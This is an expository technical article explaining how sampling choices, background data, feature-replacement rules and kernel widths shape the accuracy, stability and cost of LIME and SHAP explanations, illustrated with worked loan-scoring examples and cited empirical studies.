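# How Sampling Determines the Quality and Cost of LIME and SHAP Explanations

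## What a perturbation-based explanation computes

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both take a trained model and one input, and return a number for each feature of the input. This number, called an attribution, is the share of the prediction that the method assigns to that feature. For example, if a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 70%, an attribution of +35 for income means that the method credits income with adding 35 percentage points to some starting level. A negative attribution means that the feature lowered the score.

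People use such lists to justify decisions and to catch models that rely on the wrong things. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, so its accuracy gave no sign of a problem. But the attributions for one post fell on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

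A linear model can be explained without a special method. If its output is a sum of terms $\beta_i x_i$, then feature $i$ contributes $\beta_i x_i$, at least relative to a value of zero, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. A neural network or an ensemble of a thousand decision trees has no such term for each feature, and the person who wants the explanation often can't see inside the model, but they can run it. One run on the original input gives only one number, 70%, and only runs on altered inputs can show whether income accounts for all of that prediction or none of it.

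*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, that simulate removing features and record the effect on the model. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they reduce the results to one number per feature.

### The common loop

The user first divides the input into $d$ interpretable features, each of which the method keeps or removes as a whole. These are usually words in a text, patches of similar pixels in an image, and columns in a table. They can differ from the quantities the model computes with, which may mean nothing to a human reader.

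1. Draw $m$ masks. A mask is a list of $d$ zeros and ones, where 1 means "keep this feature" and 0 means "remove it".
2. Build an altered input from each mask, with a replacement value wherever the mask has a zero.
3. Run the model on each altered input and record the output.
4. Give each mask a weight. LIME's weights fall with distance from the original input; SHAP's regression version uses weights that depend on how many features the mask keeps.
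5. Fit a simple model, the surrogate, to the weighted pairs of masks and outputs.
6. Read off the surrogate's coefficients as the attributions.

The surrogate is normally linear in the mask $z$:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the starting level and $\phi_i$ the attribution of feature $i$.

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* illustrates the loop with a small example. A spam filter gives the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. The chapter lists five masks over the comment's seven words. The three altered comments without "channel!" score 17%, and the two with it score 99%. Each mask's weight is the fraction of words it keeps, from 0.57 to 0.86. The fitted surrogate has a large positive coefficient for "channel!" and a coefficient of zero for "visit".

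The same five masks also show how much an explanation depends on which masks are randomly drawn. In four of them, the words "For" and "channel!" are either both present or both absent. The fifth keeps "For" and drops "channel!". Without the fifth mask, no fitting procedure could have determined from the other four which of the two words made the comment look like spam.

### The value function

Every version of the loop relies on a value function $v(S)$, which gives the model's output, or its average output, when only the features in the subset $S$ are kept. Chen and colleagues compare it to a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. However, a company still makes some profit when one employee stays home, while most models have no output for an applicant without an income. Both $v(S)$ and the attributions are therefore undefined until someone decides what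 a missing income means.

In this example, that decision has already been made for a loan model with three features: income (feature 1), savings (feature 2) and age (feature 3). The score is in percent.

| Features kept | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| income | 30 |
| savings | 20 |
| age | 10 |
| income, savings | 70 |
| income, age | 30 |
| savings, age | 20 |
| all three | 70 |

The full input scores 70 and the empty one 10, so there are 60 points to divide. Of these, 30 appear only when income and savings are present together. Removing one feature at a time from the full input and recording the drop counts those 30 points twice. It gives income 50, savings 40 and age 0, a total of 90 instead of 60. Adding one feature at a time to the empty input leaves them out and gives 20, 10 and 0, a total of 30.

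The one-at-a-time approach can fail more badly than this. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) give the example of computing "1 OR 1". Hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so each value looks irrelevant on its own, although together they determine the answer. To fix this, they looked at all subsets of the values.

### The Shapley value

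Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members in 1953, as a piece of cooperative game theory. Applied to features, it works like this. Add the features one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in $v$ at the moment it arrives. Do this for every possible order and take the average. Three features have six orders:

| Order of arrival | Income | Savings | Age |
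|---|---|---|---|
| income, savings, age | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| income, age, savings | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| savings, income, age | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| savings, age, income | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| age, income, savings | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| age, savings, income | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 25 | 0 |

The Shapley values are 35 for income, 25 for savings and 0 for age. They sum to 60 because the changes in each row add up to the difference between 10 and 70.

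Many orders repeat the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them by the subset $S$ that is already present when feature $i$ arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features it equals 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 for each subset of one and 1/3 for the subset of two. For income this gives

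$$\tfrac{1}{3}(30-10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(70-20) + \tfrac{1}{6}(30-10) + \tfrac{1}{3}(70-20) = 35.$$

Shapley proved that this average is the only rule that meets four conditions. Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to the total, which is 60 in the example. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that make the same difference to every subset. The dummy condition requires an attribution of zero for a feature that never makes any difference, such as age in the example. Additivity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

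The loan example shows how these conditions determine the answer. Subtracting the starting level of 10 from every row of the value table leaves the sum of three simpler games. The first adds 20 points whenever income is present, the second adds 10 whenever savings are present, and the third adds 30 only when both are present. In the first game, savings and age are dummies, so income gets all 20 points. Savings likewise get all 10 points in the second. In the third, age is a dummy and income and savings are interchangeable, so they get 15 points each. By additivity, income must get 20 + 15 = 35 points and savings 10 + 15 = 25. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the general proof, which works the same way because every value function splits into all-or-nothing games of this kind.

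Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions in 2010 and estimated it by sampling. For each sample, they drew a random feature order and a random replacement input, then ran the model once with the feature's own value and once without it. They averaged the differences over many samples. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which treated LIME, Shapley sampling and several other methods as different ways of choosing the coefficients of the same form of linear surrogate. They proved that only the Shapley values give such a surrogate three properties: it matches the model on the original input, features absent from that input get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every subset as before. LIME's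 usual weights don't yield Shapley values, but the same kind of regression can produce them with a different choice of weights.

These uniqueness results hold for a given value function $v$. Two analysts who fill in missing incomes differently are using different value functions, so their Shapley values can contradict each other even if both compute them correctly.

### Why the methods sample

The formula needs $v$ for every subset, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. That is 8 for the loan example, 1,024 for ten features and 1,048,576 for twenty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at about twenty features. The number of model evaluations can be much higher than the number of subsets, because $v(S)$ is often an average over $B$ rows of background data, which supply values for removed features. With twenty features and 100 background rows, one exact explanation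 takes about 105 million model evaluations. Faster exact algorithms exist for some kinds of model, such as tree ensembles, but they need access to the model's structure.

For a black box with more than a handful of features, an explanation nearly always uses a sampling budget $m$ far smaller than $2^d$. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used at most 1,024 subsets per explanation. One of its data sets, German Credit, has 16 features, so this budget covers under 2% of the 65,536 possible subsets.

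### Three meanings of quality

"A good explanation" can mean several things, and extra samples don't improve all of them.

The narrowest meaning is a small sampling error, the gap between the computed attribution and the one the same method would give with unlimited samples. In the loan example, the correct attribution for income is 35, but a single random order gives either 20 or 50, with equal probability. Averaging over 100 independent random orders gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Averaging over 10,000 reduces it to 0.15, so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many orders.

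Stability is agreement between explanations of the same prediction computed with different random seeds. (*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) instead applies the word to small changes in the input or the model.) Hwang and colleagues give the example of Alice, an applicant whom a model trained on German Credit rejects with high confidence. In one SHAP run, the top three reasons are her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In a second run, for the same model and application, they are savings status, checking account status and credit history. The two lists have no features in common, so Alice would not know which one to act on.

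If two runs both have a small error relative to the same target, they must agree closely with each other, but runs can also agree closely when their error is large. Fixing the random seed, for example, gives perfect agreement by repeating the same error every time. Hwang and colleagues found a less trivial case. Compressing the background data into cluster centres made SHAP's results vary less between runs, but those results could differ sharply from the ones that the full background data produced, because the compression had changed $v$ and therefore the target being estimated.

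The values 35, 25 and 0 are exact, with no sampling error, but a surrogate that uses them can still differ from the model. For an application with only income kept, the surrogate predicts 10 + 35 = 45, while the model gives 30. Income adds 20 points when savings are missing and 50 when they are present, but never 35. An applicant who reads 35 as what the score would lose without the income figure is wrong by 15 points, because the score would drop by 50. More samples can't fix this, because three coefficients and a starting level can't represent an interaction between two features.

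Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the model on inputs near the explained one. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating it from the sampled inputs and showing it to the user. It is only a partial check because it measures the surrogate's fit, not whether its coefficients are correct, and Sarpong and Commey note that there is no ground-truth attribution to compare the coefficients with.

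An explanation can also be right about the model but wrong about the world. Štrumbelj and Kononenko let a neural network overfit a data set in which every feature was irrelevant, and then explained its predictions. The attributions correctly described patterns that the network had learned from noise and was using to make predictions, but they were worthless as an account of the data.

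## What replaces a removed feature

The loan example started from a completed table of $v(S)$. Computing the entries of such a table requires a rule for replacing removed feature values, and that rule often uses a second random sample in addition to the masks.

### Text, images and tables

Text is the simplest case, because LIME can delete words. In bag-of-words models, which represent a text by its word counts, a removed word gets a count of zero, as Lundberg and Lee describe. The shortened text is still a possible input, but deletion can change a statement's meaning instead of leaving part of it unspecified. Without "not", the review "The film is not bad" becomes "The film is bad".

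Pixels have no blank value, so by default LIME fills each removed patch with that patch's mean colour. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried this rule and seven others on a photograph of a band-aid. The others included filling the patch with black, the mean colour of the whole image or the mean colour of the neighbouring patches. None of the eight explanations ranked the band-aid as the most important patch. Such rules work poorly when the new colour resembles the old one, or when the outline of the patch reveals what it covered.

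Most models for tables need a number in every column, so a removed feature has to be replaced with another value. Categories such as occupation need extra care because analysts often encode them as several yes/no columns, exactly one of which is "yes". A method that removes those columns one at a time may give the model an applicant with two occupations or none. Hwang and colleagues avoid this by treating the encoding as part of the model, so that each mask keeps or removes the occupation as a whole.

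### Three value functions

Let $x_S$ be the explained input's values for the kept features, $\bar S$ the set of removed features, and $X$ a random input from the data. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) lists the three usual definitions.

The baseline value function takes every replacement from one fixed reference input $b$:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

The marginal value function averages over replacements from the whole data set, whatever the kept values are:

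$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional value function averages only over inputs that share the kept values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

With nothing kept, the first gives the model's output for the reference input, and the other two both give the average prediction.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version and then simplified it in two steps. If the features are independent, the kept values carry no information about the removed ones, so the conditional average equals the marginal one. If the model is also linear, averaging its outputs gives the same result as running it once on the average values, which is a baseline calculation. Real data rarely meet either assumption. The usual implementation of KernelSHAP, the regression-based version of SHAP, still uses marginal replacement,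 so it generally doesn't compute SHAP values as originally defined.

### Two correlated features

A small population shows how far the definitions can diverge. Of 100 loan applicants, 50 have a high income and 50 a low one, and homeownership goes with income:

| | Homeowner | Renter |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 45 | 5 |
| Low income | 5 | 45 |

The model gives a score of 80 to anyone with a high income and 30 to anyone else. It does not use the homeownership column. The applicant whose score is being explained is a homeowner with a high income. The baseline version uses a renter with a low income as its reference input.

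| | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$, nothing kept | 30 | 55 | 55 |
| $v$, income kept | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| $v$, homeownership kept | 30 | 55 | 75 |
| $v$, both kept | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Attribution of income | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| Attribution of homeownership | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The marginal and conditional columns differ in only one entry, which is 75 in the conditional column. Of the 50 homeowners, 45 have a high income, so the average score among homeowners is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75. Knowing that someone owns a home raises the expected score by 20 points, although the model does not use homeownership. The Shapley formula gives homeownership half of 20 plus half of 0, which is 10, and income half of 25 plus half of 5, which is 15.

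The dummy condition still holds here because homeownership changes $v$ under the conditional definition, even though it doesn't change the model's output. The baseline column depends just as heavily on the choice of reference. If the reference were a high-income applicant, income would get zero as well.

### The background rows are a sample too

Nobody can average over a whole population, so implementations of the marginal version average over $B$ rows of background data, $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(B)}$:

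$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} f\bigl(x_S,\, z^{(j)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Because Shapley values are additive, the Shapley values of this average equal the average of the Shapley values computed with each row as the only baseline. In the example, each low-income row gives income an attribution of 50 and each high-income row gives it 0. If a random background of 100 rows contains 56 high-income applicants, the exact attribution for that background is 0.44 × 50 = 22, while the value for the whole population is 25. Evaluating all four subsets removes the sampling error from the masks, but the result for that background is still 22.

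As $m$ grows, the estimate therefore converges to the answer for those $B$ rows. The single-row attributions have a standard deviation of 25, so the background contributes a standard error of $25/\sqrt{B}$, or 2.5 points with 100 random rows. As with random feature orders, cutting this error tenfold takes a hundred times as many rows.

The alternative to a fixed background is to draw a fresh row for each mask, or for each feature order, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did. With 5,000 fresh rows, their procedure would estimate income's attribution in the example with a standard error of 0.35. A fixed background of 5,000 rows would contribute the same error, but each mask would then require 5,000 model evaluations instead of one. Fresh rows add noise to each output, because a mask's result depends on which row is drawn with it. That noise averages out as $m$ grows, and the estimate approaches the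 answer for the whole pool of rows.

Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, developed the regression version of this idea for any value function that averages over a random quantity. Their method pairs each sampled mask with one independent draw of that quantity. It still computes the full average for the empty and complete subsets, because the regression uses those two values as fixed constraints. They proved that the estimates converge to the Shapley values of the averaged function.

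Covert and Lee tested two methods that explain a model's behaviour over an entire data set, so the random draw was a data example. On both data sets they used, the estimators that computed the full average for every subset were too slow to run to convergence. The same mathematics applies to marginal replacement for a single prediction, where the random draw is a background row, but Covert and Lee did not measure the gain in that case.

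### How many rows, and which ones

SHAP's documentation suggests using 100 randomly drawn rows as the background. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested that advice on 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital, drew 100 different random backgrounds at each of several sizes, and used each background to explain the predictions for the same 13,476 patients. They used DeepExplainer, a SHAP variant for neural networks that needs a background but doesn't sample masks.

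Increasing the number of rows from 100 to 1,000 cut the variance of the attributions, summed over patients, from 153 to 11 for age and from 27 to 5 for heart rate. Simple random sampling predicts a tenfold drop, so both results are in the expected range. The ranking of features by overall importance stabilized more slowly. A score that equals 1 when two rankings put the same features next to each other rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. The ranks of the most and least important features changed less than those of features in the middle.

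Hwang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on Give Me Some Credit, a data set of borrowers with ten features. They used 1,024 masks, enough to cover every subset of the features, so the choice of masks could not cause disagreement between runs. For a neural network and 100 random background rows, the set of top three features still differed between two runs in 49% of comparisons, and the most important feature differed in 43%. With 1,600 rows, the top three differed in 19%.

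Results on two smaller data sets separate the two sources of error more fully. On Diabetes, which has eight features, using all 313 training rows as the background eliminated the disagreement. On German Credit, where the same budget covers only a small part of the subsets, 9–13% of comparisons still differed with all 790 training rows as the background.

Each extra background row adds computation for every mask, so a small background that represents the data well would be valuable. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) selected one by kernel thinning, an algorithm that picks real rows so that the averages of a large class of smooth functions over those rows closely match their averages over the full data. They proved that the resulting error in $v(S)$ is at most a constant times the remaining mismatch.

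They compared the selected rows with random backgrounds of the same size on five data sets. They treated the explanation computed from the full validation data, or from a truncated version for large data sets, as the correct answer. Kernel thinning reduced the mean error of SHAP attributions by 21–45%. In their wider experiments, it often matched the accuracy of random rows with between a third and half of the model evaluations. Selecting the rows added little time. Reducing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second, while explaining 9,000 predictions with 128 background rows took half an hour.

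Hwang and colleagues found a smaller benefit than Baniecki and colleagues, who had measured a 39% lower error for KernelSHAP on data from the same source. On Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that kernel thinning lowered the disagreement about the leading feature from 43% to 32%, but its explanations were about as far from the full-background answer as those from random rows. The two studies used different models and background sizes, so the gain probably varies from case to case. A lower average error doesn't guarantee a stable ranking when several features have nearly equal attributions.

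Clustering is a worse way to shrink the background than selecting rows from it, even though its results vary little between runs. Cluster centres are averages, and a model's output for an average input can be far from its average output. Suppose a decision tree gives a score of 80 to incomes above 50,000 and 30 to the rest. Two applicants who earn 20,000 and 100,000 have an average score of 55, but their average income of 60,000 scores 80. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that replacing the full background with cluster centres changed the top three features in 89% of comparisons, compared with 16% for kernel thinning and 6% for random rows.

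### Inputs that could not exist

With all of these backgrounds, marginal replacement combines one person's kept values with another person's values for the removed features, without checking that they fit together. For example, it can pair an applicant's 40 years of employment with an age of 22. The training data contains no such people, so nothing constrains the model's scores for them, and those scores can make an explanation misleading.

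*RelShap* (2026) rules out the worst combinations by restricting both the background rows and the subsets to combinations that are valid under the relationships in the data. It leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. The more common remedy is to estimate the conditional value function by drawing the removed features' values from their distribution given the values of the kept features.

Using only background rows that match the kept values exactly works for one yes/no column like homeownership. But ten kept yes/no features have 1,024 possible combinations, so a background of 1,000 rows contains less than one match per combination on average. A continuous feature may have no exact match. Accepting similar rows provides more matches, but the looser the criterion, the closer the result comes to marginal replacement.

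Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared this approach with several others. Some methods assume a known form for the data, such as a normal distribution, and draw from it. Others train a generative model to produce the missing values. A further group skips the drawing altogether, using the fact that a conditional average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error:

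$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

A regression that predicts the model's output from the kept features alone estimates $v(S)$ directly. Fitting a separate regression for each subset takes 254 regressions for eight features and over a million for twenty. A single regression can handle all subsets if it also receives the mask as an input, though this loses some accuracy.

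Olsen and colleagues found that methods that assume a distribution for the data were the most accurate when the assumption was nearly right. When the distribution is unknown, they recommend generative models or a regression model of the same type as the model being explained. Regression often takes longer to train than methods that draw samples, but then explains each prediction faster.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoided most of the training computation by using TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a data set as part of its input and makes predictions for new rows without further training, so it can estimate $v(S)$ for successive subsets without being retrained. They tested it on simulated data with eight features, where they could calculate the true conditional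 values and evaluate all 256 subsets.

Methods that assumed normal or nearly normal data performed best in that test, as expected, since the data were normally distributed. They did notably worse when the data came from a different distribution. With correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 between neighbouring features, TabPFN was more accurate than the generative models. Across all the experiments, TabPFN was usually the best method, and when it wasn't, it came close in a fraction of the time.

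A poor estimate of the conditional distribution shifts $v(S)$, and sampling more masks can't correct this error. Conditional estimates also vary between runs. On the Diabetes dataset, Hwang and colleagues found that the leading feature differed between conditional runs in 5–6% of comparisons, and between marginal runs in 7–9%. The conditional runs used 1,000 draws and the marginal runs used 100 background rows, which alone could explain the lower rate for conditional runs.

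### Filling in images

Inpainting is the nearest equivalent for images. A generative network fills the removed region with plausible content based on the visible parts of the picture, though it usually produces one version instead of an average over many. Lindl and colleagues added inpainting to LIME using the LaMa network and compared the result with LIME-G, an earlier method that uses an older network, DeepFill.

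They first measured realism by comparing the features that a classifier extracts from real and altered images. The distance was 30.5 when removed regions were filled with LIME's mean colours, 6.7 when they were inpainted with LaMa, and 56.5 with DeepFill. Inpainting regions with a weak network therefore produced less natural images than filling them with flat colour did.

A good network such as LaMa can use a few pixels left visible at the edge of the gap to paint the removed object back in. In one picture, it restored the rose hips that the mask was supposed to remove. Lindl and colleagues therefore widened each gap by a few pixels.

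To judge the explanations, they cropped each of 100 images to the region that the attributions marked as important and checked how well the classifier still recognised it. Their score is lower, and therefore better, when the crop is small and the classifier's confidence is high. LaMa with gaps widened by three pixels averaged −1.82 and ordinary LIME −1.63. That difference is small compared with the spread between images, where the middle half of the scores covered a range of more than 1.

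The improved explanations were also less stable and slower to compute. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement among ten repeated explanations was 0.89 for LIME, 0.85 for LaMa and 0.72 for DeepFill. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting is less stable because LIME always paints a given patch the same colour, whereas an inpainted patch depends on which other patches are missing. An explanation took 4.4 seconds with LIME, about 9 with DeepFill and about 12 with LaMa.

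### The case for marginal replacement

Whether to use conditional replacement is still debated, according to Olsen and colleagues. These problems with unnatural inputs are a reason to prefer it when it is computationally feasible, and Olsen and Christensen call it the standard in the field. Olsen and colleagues also report that *Explaining by Removing* argues that only the conditional version agrees with the usual axioms of probability. However, there is also a good argument against conditional replacement.

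The argument is that marginal replacement describes the model, while conditional replacement mixes the model with correlations in the data. The difference is plainest for a linear model with weights $w_i$. Lundberg and Lee give its SHAP values under marginal replacement as

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]),$$

so a feature with a weight of zero always gets an attribution of zero. Under conditional replacement it can get a positive or negative share, as homeownership did. For an auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model uses a forbidden feature, an attribution of 10 for a column that the model never reads is a false alarm. For someone who wants to know what a person's homeownership reveals about their likely score, the same 10 points are informative.

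Conditional replacement can also hide a difference between models. Suppose the correlation in the example were perfect, with 50 high-income homeowners and 50 low-income renters. One model outputs 80 for applicants with a high income and 30 for the rest, and a second outputs 80 for homeowners and 30 for renters. Their outputs match for every applicant in the data. For a high-income homeowner, conditional replacement assigns 12.5 points to each feature under both models. Marginal replacement assigns all 25 points to income under the first model and to homeownership under the second.

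If this applicant sells the house and starts renting, the first model's score stays at 80 and the second's drops to 30. Only the marginal attributions reveal this difference, and only because the method ran both models on a high-income renter, a kind of applicant absent from the data.

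## How LIME samples, weights and fits

Once a replacement rule has fixed the model's output for every mask, LIME still needs a way to draw masks, weight them and fit a surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input $x$ as the solution to an optimisation problem:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$G$ is a family of simple models, such as linear models or decision trees. The loss $L$ measures how badly the surrogate $g$ reproduces the model $f$ near $x$, and the function $\pi_x$ sets how much each altered input counts. $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For linear surrogates, $\Omega$ is zero if at most $K$ features have a nonzero coefficient and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to $K$ features.

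Finding the best $K$ features exactly would mean comparing every possible selection. LIME therefore uses a shortcut, and it fills in the common loop as follows:

1. Draw $m$ masks. For each one, pick at random how many features to keep, and then which ones.
2. Give each mask $z$ the weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the altered input and the original, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width.
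3. Select $K$ features with Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A strong penalty sets every coefficient to zero. Relaxing it lets features in a few at a time, until there are $K$ of them.
4. Fit a linear surrogate to those $K$ features by minimising the weighted squared loss $\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(v(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$, where $v(z)$ is the model's output for mask $z$.

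Step 4 is necessary because the Lasso penalty also shrinks the coefficients of the features it lets in.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure cannot explain some model behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no list of present and absent patches can show why.

### What the library does

The official LIME library differs from the paper in several places. The defaults below come from the library's documentation and from its source code, which uithub mirrors. The last two rows follow from the others.

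| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable feature | a word, wherever it occurs | a patch of similar pixels | a column's value, grouped into a range |
| Drawing a mask | remove a random number of words, from 1 to $d$ | keep each patch with probability 1/2 | keep each numerical column with probability of about 1/4 |
| Distance | cosine, times 100 | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ |
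| Sampling budget $m$ | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Features in the final fit | 10 | all | 10 |
| Weight with half the features removed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Weight with all features removed | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.41 |

The text and image kernels are the same despite their different widths, because the text code multiplies both the cosine distance $D$ and the width $\sigma$ by 100. The distance between the original and a mask that keeps $k$ of $d$ features is $1 - \sqrt{k/d}$ before this scaling. The code halves the exponent, so the weight is $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$.

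The masks, however, are distributed very differently for text and images. For a 100-word text, LIME generates about as many variants with five words missing as with fifty. For an image with 100 patches, 96% of masks keep between 40 and 60 patches. With 1,000 altered images per explanation, only about one explanation in 25 would include any image with 70 or more patches intact. Image LIME therefore gets almost no direct information from images that resemble the original, and changing the kernel can't fix this because the kernel only weights images that were sampled.

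For tables, the library divides each numerical column into ranges at the quartiles of the training data. Each interpretable feature is a statement such as "income between 40,000 and 60,000". For every altered row, the library draws a range for each column and then a value within that range. The mask has a 1 for each column where the drawn range contains the applicant's value. A "kept" income can therefore still change, for example from 58,000 to 41,000.

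The library draws each column separately, which destroys all correlations between columns (Gruber, *LIME and Sampling*). Marginal replacement with background rows at least preserves correlations among the removed features, because their values come from the same person.

The kernel does little to focus the fit on tabular samples near the original row. A row with every column changed still gets 41% of the original's weight. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) say in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that the default width is too large to be truly local.

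The library uses Lasso only on request. If the user asks for six features or fewer, the library adds them one at a time, choosing the one that most improves the weighted fit. For a longer explanation, it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The final fit is a ridge regression, which adds $\lambda\sum_i \phi_i^2$ to the weighted loss, with $\lambda = 1$. With 1,000 image masks, this penalty shrinks the coefficients by about 1%.

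Other implementations can use much smaller samples. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, defaults to 50 masks. The official library's segmentation produced about 60 patches per photograph in the tests in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021). Fifty masks can't determine a separate coefficient for each of 60 patches without a penalty or some other assumption.

The cap on the number of features can also distort the attributions of those that remain. Suppose each of 100 words in a text adds half a point to the score. A surrogate with all 100 words gives each a coefficient of 0.5. With the default limit of ten words, each of the ten gets about 3.6. The number of removed words varies so much between masks that a text that keeps one word has probably kept many others too. The coefficients of the ten words therefore include much of what the other ninety contribute.

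### Kernel width is part of the question

It is tempting to treat the kernel width as a technical setting that makes the estimate more or less noisy. But it also changes the quantity that LIME estimates. The loan example, in which income and savings are worth 30 extra points together, shows this exactly. As a formula, its value table is

$$v(z) = 10 + 20z_1 + 10z_2 + 30z_1z_2,$$

where $z_1$ is 1 if income is present and $z_2$ is 1 if savings are present. Age has no effect. Suppose that masks keep each feature independently with probability $p$, and that there are unlimited samples. Savings are then present with probability $p$, and the best linear fit averages income's effects without and with them:

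$$\phi_1 = 20(1-p) + 50p = 20 + 30p$$

In the same way, savings get $10 + 30p$. The intercept is $10 - 30p^2$.

| $p$ | Income | Savings | Sum | Surrogate's prediction for the full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 45 | 53.1 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 25 | 60 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 47 | 37 | 84 | 69.7 |
| limit of 1 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 70 |

None of these rows contains sampling error. They measure different quantities, ranging from income's contribution when most of the other information is missing to the drop in the applicant's prediction when only income is removed. The last row matches the result of removing one feature at a time from the full input.

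The model's output rises by 60 points between the empty input and the full one, but the attributions sum to 60 only at $p = 0.5$. Each of the two coefficients includes $30p$ for the interaction, so their sum includes $60p$, although the interaction adds only 30 points to the output. LIME's regression doesn't prevent this mismatch because it treats the full and empty inputs as ordinary data points, if it samples them at all. Even at $p = 0.5$, the agreement is partly luck, because the surrogate is 7.5 points too low at both inputs (2.5 instead of 10, and 62.5 instead of 70) and the errors cancel. SHAP's regression avoids the problem by forcing the surrogate to match the model at both inputs.

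The library's introduction nevertheless encourages users to subtract coefficients from the prediction. In its example, a newsgroup post has a 57% probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Subtracting both coefficients gives 31%, and removing the words does bring the probability close to that. In the loan example at $p = 0.5$, the same subtraction is off by 15 percentage points for income.

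Changing the weights, as LIME does, can have the same effect as changing $p$. With Euclidean distance between masks, $D^2$ is the number of removed features, so each additional removed feature reduces the weight by the same factor. With a kernel width of 0.48, that factor is nine, and masks drawn with $p = 0.5$ then give a weighted sample with the same composition as one drawn with $p = 0.9$.

The default kernel width for tables is far larger. With 20 numerical columns it is 3.4, and the kernel raises the effective $p$ only from 0.25 to 0.26. At that width, income would get about 28 points and savings about 18.

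For images, the effect of the default width depends on the number of patches. If the loan example's three features were the only patches in an image, LIME's attributions would converge to about 43 points for income and 33 for savings. With 97 more patches that have no effect, they would converge to about 35 and 25. A finer segmentation therefore changes the attributions of patches that haven't changed. In the three-patch case, even age gets 0.2 points, because cosine weights don't correspond to removing features independently.

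Changing the width can also reverse an attribution's sign. Suppose a sentiment model scores "not bad" at 75, "bad" at 15, "not" at 40 and an empty text at 50. Adding "bad" lowers the score by 35 when "not" is absent and raises it by 35 when "not" is present, so the coefficient of "bad" is $-35 + 70p$. This is −17.5 at $p = 0.25$ and +28 at $p = 0.9$. The documentation of ELI5, a library with its own version of LIME, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

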